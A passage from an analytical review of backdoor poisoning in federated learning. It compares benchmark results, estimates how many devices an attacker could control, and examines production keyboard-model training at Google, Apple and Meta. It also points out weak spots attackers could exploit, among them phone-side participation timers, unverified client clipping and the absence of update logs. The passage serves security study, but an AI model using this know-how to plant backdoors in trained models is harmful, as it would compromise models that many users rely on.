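
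The single-shot results, which include a 76% success rate on CIFAR-10 against Krum, may still somewhat overstate what an attacker could achieve. *BackFed* explains that Krum favoured the scaled updates because they resembled one another, which makes sense only if several compromised clients took part in the same round.

### The server's learning rate

*BackFed* also varied the server's learning rate, $\eta$, for the fixed-pattern attack, where $\eta = 1$ gives the plain average. At a high rate, the backdoor took hold sooner but also faded sooner once the attack stopped. With $\eta = 0.1$, it took longer to plant and lasted longer. The researchers recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

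The server's learning rate could have a large effect on measured lifespans. With $\eta = 0.1$, honest clients change the model a tenth as much per round as with $\eta = 1$. If nothing else differs, they might need roughly ten times as many rounds to erase the same backdoor, so a lifespan of 100 rounds in one paper could correspond to ten in another. The image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues and the full-combination attack of Liu and colleagues both moved the model a tenth of the way to the average. Neves used a rate of 1, so a low rate can't explain why many of the backdoors in Neves's experiments lasted hundreds of rounds.

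The learning rate may also explain an odd result in *BackFed*. On CIFAR-10, the fixed pattern peaked at 71% under plain averaging, lower than the 91% under the median and 95% under the trimmed mean, which are meant to be defences. Yet its lifespan was 263 rounds under plain averaging, compared with six under the median and 20 under the trimmed mean. A lower server learning rate for plain averaging would produce both the lower peak and the longer lifespan. If that is the reason, the comparison between these aggregation rules partly reflects how fast the server changed the model.

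### What ten per cent of clients means

*BackFed* is one group's re-implementation, and its researchers acknowledge that their code may contain errors. A weak result could mean that the original attack was overrated or that the group tuned it poorly. *BackDFL* (2026) could serve as a check because it implements the distributed attack, Neurotoxin, A3FL and IBA in a separate framework. It also covers decentralised federated learning, in which no central server combines the updates.

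*BackFed* includes a practical obstacle that most attack papers ignore. Many of the attacks need much more computation than honest training, so a compromised client may miss the server's deadline. The server would then leave out its update, and the attacker would take part less often than expected from the share of compromised clients. The problem is likely to be worst for attacks with the most elaborate triggers.

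The benchmark's assumption about the number of compromised clients is much more generous to the attacker. Ten per cent of clients means ten clients on CIFAR-10, 355 on FEMNIST and 8,000 on Reddit. In *BackFed*'s largest dataset, a collection of tweets, it would mean about 66,000 accounts. Ten per cent is a large share even in a small simulation, because with ten clients per round the attacker has an average of one compromised client in every round.

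Random selection in *BackFed* therefore stops the attackers from coordinating their timing, but still leaves them with many compromised clients. Losing that coordination is enough to defeat the distributed attack and weaken the methods designed for durability. The fixed pattern and the optimised triggers survived random selection, but *BackFed* did not test them with few compromised clients. Neves's runs with 1% and 0.1% of clients compromised come closer to such a test, and they suggest that the attacker can still insert the backdoor but may have to wait much longer.

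## What deployed systems imply

Whether a real attacker could control the share of clients these simulations assume depends on the cost of taking over devices and on how the operator runs training. Companies have published many of the relevant figures, mostly in privacy and engineering papers that contain little about backdoors.

### How many devices an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker who tampers with updates could compromise up to about 0.01% of the clients in a cross-device system, and one who tampers only with data up to about 0.1%. They base these ranges on earlier publications and discussions among specialists at a Google workshop, so the figures are expert judgement rather than measurements. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

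The limits differ because data poisoning doesn't require the attacker to break into the phone's software. In the paper's version, the attacker poisons the data only once, before training starts, and never sees the model.

An attacker who poisons a phone's data once can affect many rounds without doing anything more, because every round the phone joins may use the bad examples as long as they stay on it. But they may not stay there long. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* recommends that apps delete old training data after a set time. Apple's system, which Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021) describe in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, can delete records after a chosen number of days and keep only a random sample of what a user did.

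Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider the cost of tampering with updates. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into them, pay for access to an existing network of infected phones, or build such a network by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid Android's malware and abuse checks and might have to pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. The researchers argue that the attacker could instead use this access for bank fraud, ransomware or password theft. An attacker who controls more than 10% of clients is more likely to be an insider at the app's maker, who could probably control the server as well.

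This is a strong argument against the largest shares in the literature, since 250 million phones at $25 each would cost more than $6 billion. It is much weaker against the share that the paper considers practical, because a thousand phones, or 0.01% of ten million, would cost $25,000 plus the engineers' pay. An attacker with a political aim might also have little interest in bank fraud.

### Results for untargeted attacks

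Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted poisoning, which is meant to reduce the model's overall accuracy. Their largest simulation trained a model on handwritten characters with 34,000 clients, 50 of which took part in each round. When the server used norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attackers with a realistic share of clients reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, in which 0.1% of clients tampered with their updates, accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm clipping and did not fall with the other two rules.

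The paper also concludes that plain averaging is highly robust, but its figures are less clear. According to the introduction, attackers who controlled 0.01% of clients and tampered with updates reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%. A later section puts the loss at only about two points. The paper also scores a model by the highest accuracy it reached in any round, so a model that the attacker ruined late in training would keep its earlier score.

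Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to client sampling, which leaves many rounds with no attacker. If 0.01% of clients were compromised and the server sampled 50 per round, only 0.5% of rounds would include a compromised client. But Google now trains keyboard models with 6,500 phones per round, and with the same share compromised, about 48% of rounds would include one. The explanation therefore doesn't apply to systems with such large rounds.

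The accuracy results are weak evidence about backdoors, which are meant to leave main-task accuracy unchanged. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, while untargeted mislabelling has no effect even on an unprotected system. Their estimates of cost and of realistic shares of compromised clients are more useful here, because taking over a phone is equally hard whatever the attacker then sends from it.

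### What companies have published

Google's Gboard keyboard had more than a billion installations in 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018). The population for any one model is far smaller, because Google trains separate models for different languages and countries. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) lists 13 next-word models and estimates populations ranging from 830,000 phones for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil.

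*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for Gboard, including some for a Japanese model. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's system.

| System | Population | Devices training at once | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, early next-word model | 1.5 million users took part | Typically a few hundred | 3,000 rounds in 5 days |
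| Gboard, 13 next-word models (2023) | 0.83 to 16.6 million | At least 6,500 | 530 to 3,600 rounds |
| Gboard, Japanese model, older system (2026) | 35.5 million available | 6,500 | 3,000 rounds in 38 days |
| Meta, next-word model | About 100 million | 130 to 2,600 | Until the model reached a target accuracy |

Google and Apple both apply the eligibility rules described earlier, and Apple also requires users to opt in. Both companies use device attestation, a check that the phone is genuine. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage et al., 2023) explains that Google uses it to protect against botnets, networks of hijacked devices. Attestation can't detect someone deliberately typing misleading text on a genuine phone. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* mentions the possible concern of content farms that use uncompromised phones, but does not address it.

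Some systems don't choose clients the way the earlier calculations assume. In Apple's system, the server sets a probability and each phone decides at random whether to run a task, so the selection is random only if the phone's software follows the rules. Meta's system can also work without rounds. A new device starts training as soon as another finishes, and the server changes the model whenever it has received enough updates. It may combine far fewer updates at a time than there are devices training, which gives each poisoned update more weight.

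### How often 1,000 compromised phones could take part

One of the US English models in Xu and colleagues' list trained for 2,800 rounds on an estimated 13 million phones. Suppose 1,000 of these phones were compromised but otherwise typical. With 6,500 phones per round, an average round would include 0.5 compromised phones, and about 39% of rounds would include at least one. Over the whole run, the 1,000 phones would together send about 1,400 updates.

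An attacker's phones may be available much more often than typical ones. In the older system that trained the Japanese model, only 24% of the available phones ever contributed, and the server was more likely to choose phones that were available often or at unpopular times. An attacker could leave phones on a charger all day. Their chance of selection would then depend mainly on how many other phones were waiting at the same moment, and much less on the total population. If 50,000 phones were waiting at the start of each round and 1,000 of them were the attacker's, these would fill 2% of the places, or 130 per round. (The 50,000 is only an illustration.)

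Google limits how often a phone can take part, for privacy reasons. After each appearance, a timer makes the phone ineligible for two to six days, depending on which of the 13 models is being trained. The timer for this US English model was two days. A phone could take part at most seven times, with at least 371 rounds between appearances. The table shows how such a limit affects 1,000 compromised phones over 2,800 rounds, assuming their appearances are spread randomly.

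| Compromised phones | Updates in total | Average per round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical availability | 1,400 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Always available, no limit | 364,000 | 130 | All |
| Always available, at most seven times each | 7,000 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Always available, at most three times each | 3,000 | 1.1 | 66% |

The limit hardly affects typical phones, which take part only 1.4 times on average, but it greatly restricts phones that are always available and prevents a prolonged attack from any single phone. In the test by Qin and colleagues, one client would take part about five times in 50 rounds. With gaps of at least 371 rounds, five appearances would take nearly 1,500 rounds, and the backdoor could fade during each gap.

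However, the timer runs on the phone itself, as McMahan, Xu and Zhang explain in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024). The server would have trouble enforcing the limit because it doesn't track individual phones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attestation token contains no device identifier, and the service discards the token and the network address before it combines the updates. The limit therefore works only on phones that run the genuine software.

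An attacker could also target a model trained on fewer phones. The model for Portuguese in Portugal used the same round size with only 830,000 phones. A thousand compromised phones, worth $25,000, would be 0.12% of that population. An average round would include nearly eight of them, and almost every round would include at least one, so the attacker could participate almost continuously. The poisoned updates would still make up only 0.12% of the average.

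### Clipping and noise in production

With 6,500 phones per round, an attacker would have to multiply an update by about 6,500 to replace the model completely, which clipping should prevent. Xu and colleagues chose a clipping bound of 5 for a British English model, so a single update could move the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008.

In their published algorithms, though, each phone clips its own update, and under secure aggregation the server can't check that it did. Without secure aggregation the server could clip the updates again, but Xu and colleagues don't describe this. Protection against model replacement in this design therefore also depends on attestation.

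Google then adds random noise for differential privacy. In the 2023 models, the standard deviation of this noise was seven times the clipping bound, which is enough to hide one phone's contribution. A coordinated group is a different matter. The method builds the running total of updates from partial sums, each with its own noise. After up to 530 rounds, the length of the European Portuguese run, there are at most nine partial sums. In any one direction, the noise in the total then has a standard deviation of at most

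$$7\sqrt{9} = 21$$

times the clipping bound. In that run, 1,000 typical compromised phones would send about 4,150 updates. If these all pointed the same way, they would add up to as much as 4,150 times the bound. Honest training could still counteract them, but the noise alone would not. More generally, *Your Privacy My Cloak* reports that privacy noise does not reliably stop backdoors.

### A system in which phones no longer train

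Google's newest system changes what an attacker can do. According to Daly and colleagues, phones upload encrypted training examples, and training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments. These are protected parts of a computer that hide data from the operator and let outsiders verify which program is running. Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition it introduced in 2024.

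Daly and colleagues don't discuss poisoning, but their design limits attackers to poisoning data unless they can break into the protected hardware. Phones no longer compute updates, so a compromised phone can't scale one up or skip the clipping. An approved program could in principle also check the uploads for suspicious examples, although the paper doesn't describe such a check.

On the other hand, the attacker no longer needs to control phones throughout training. For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and then used all of them over 3,000 rounds. If 1,000 of the uploads were poisoned, the server would use them about 1,100 times in total, and about 31% of rounds would include at least one, even if the attacker lost every phone after the sixth day.

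The server also limits how often each device can take part, and unlike the timer on the phone, this limit doesn't depend on the attacker's device. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, the maximum fell from eight times per device in the older system to three in the new one, and the minimum gap between a device's contributions rose from 561 rounds to 1,822. A thousand phones could therefore contribute at most 3,000 times instead of 8,000.

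### Other advantages for the attacker

Privacy protections make it harder to investigate an attack. Google doesn't log individual updates even when it isn't using secure aggregation, according to Zhang and colleagues. Engineers who later discovered a backdoor would have no stored updates to help them trace it to particular phones.

Ordinary quality checks might also miss a backdoor. Before releasing a model, Google compares it with the current one on real users' phones. In the test by Daly and colleagues, each group had 3.5 million devices, and the main measures included typing speed and how often users changed the suggested words. A backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase would hardly affect these averages.

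Operators also keep retraining their models. Google released a Spanish model with formal privacy guarantees in 2022 and had trained an improved version by 2023. Each new run gives another chance to an attacker who still controls enough phones. But Xu and colleagues started from models trained on public web pages, not from the previous keyboard model. A backdoor in the old version would not automatically carry over, so the attacker would have to plant it again.

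The estimate of 0.01% may also be too low for some attackers. Malware in a popular app could reach many phones at once, and fake clients might not need phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep out fake clients, and argue that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation before using federated learning. This is sensible advice, but their results don't cover systems with weak attestation.

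### Hospitals and banks

Population size offers no protection in cross-silo training, because a compromised member is usually present in every round. If one of ten equally weighted hospitals is compromised, it supplies 10% of every average. The 1,000 typical phones in the US English example would supply about 0.008%, or 1,300 times less. An attacker in cross-silo training can also choose when to act.

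Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider tampering with updates impractical in this setting. The members have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software, and anyone who attacked the others would risk legal action. They add that an attacker would have to stay inside a member's systems for a long time, whereas large data breaches are usually brief and only involve stealing information.

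The point about contracts is reasonable, and members who know one another can exclude a suspect more easily than Google can exclude an anonymous phone. The point about time is less convincing for backdoors, because model replacement can work in a single round if the server doesn't limit the size of updates. An intruder might then need access only briefly, near the end of training.

The paper also tested data poisoning with 50 organisations, each of which held data from many users. The researchers either spread malicious users evenly across the organisations or concentrated them in a few. Neither arrangement noticeably affected accuracy. These attacks were again untargeted, so the result doesn't rule out a backdoor planted through one organisation's data.

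### The record of incidents

Researchers planted all the backdoors described above in simulations. Xu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Daly and colleagues don't report any backdoor in a deployed model in their accounts of Gboard. Shejwalkar and colleagues base their estimates of realistic attackers on expert judgement rather than recorded attacks.

The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. The Gboard papers are about privacy and system design, so Google would be unlikely to report a security incident in them. A successful backdoor would also be hard to notice, and a company that found one might not disclose it. If, for example, each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, ten successful attacks would have about a 60% chance of leaving no public record. The lack of reports would be stronger evidence if operators regularly searched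 their finished models for backdoors and published the results.
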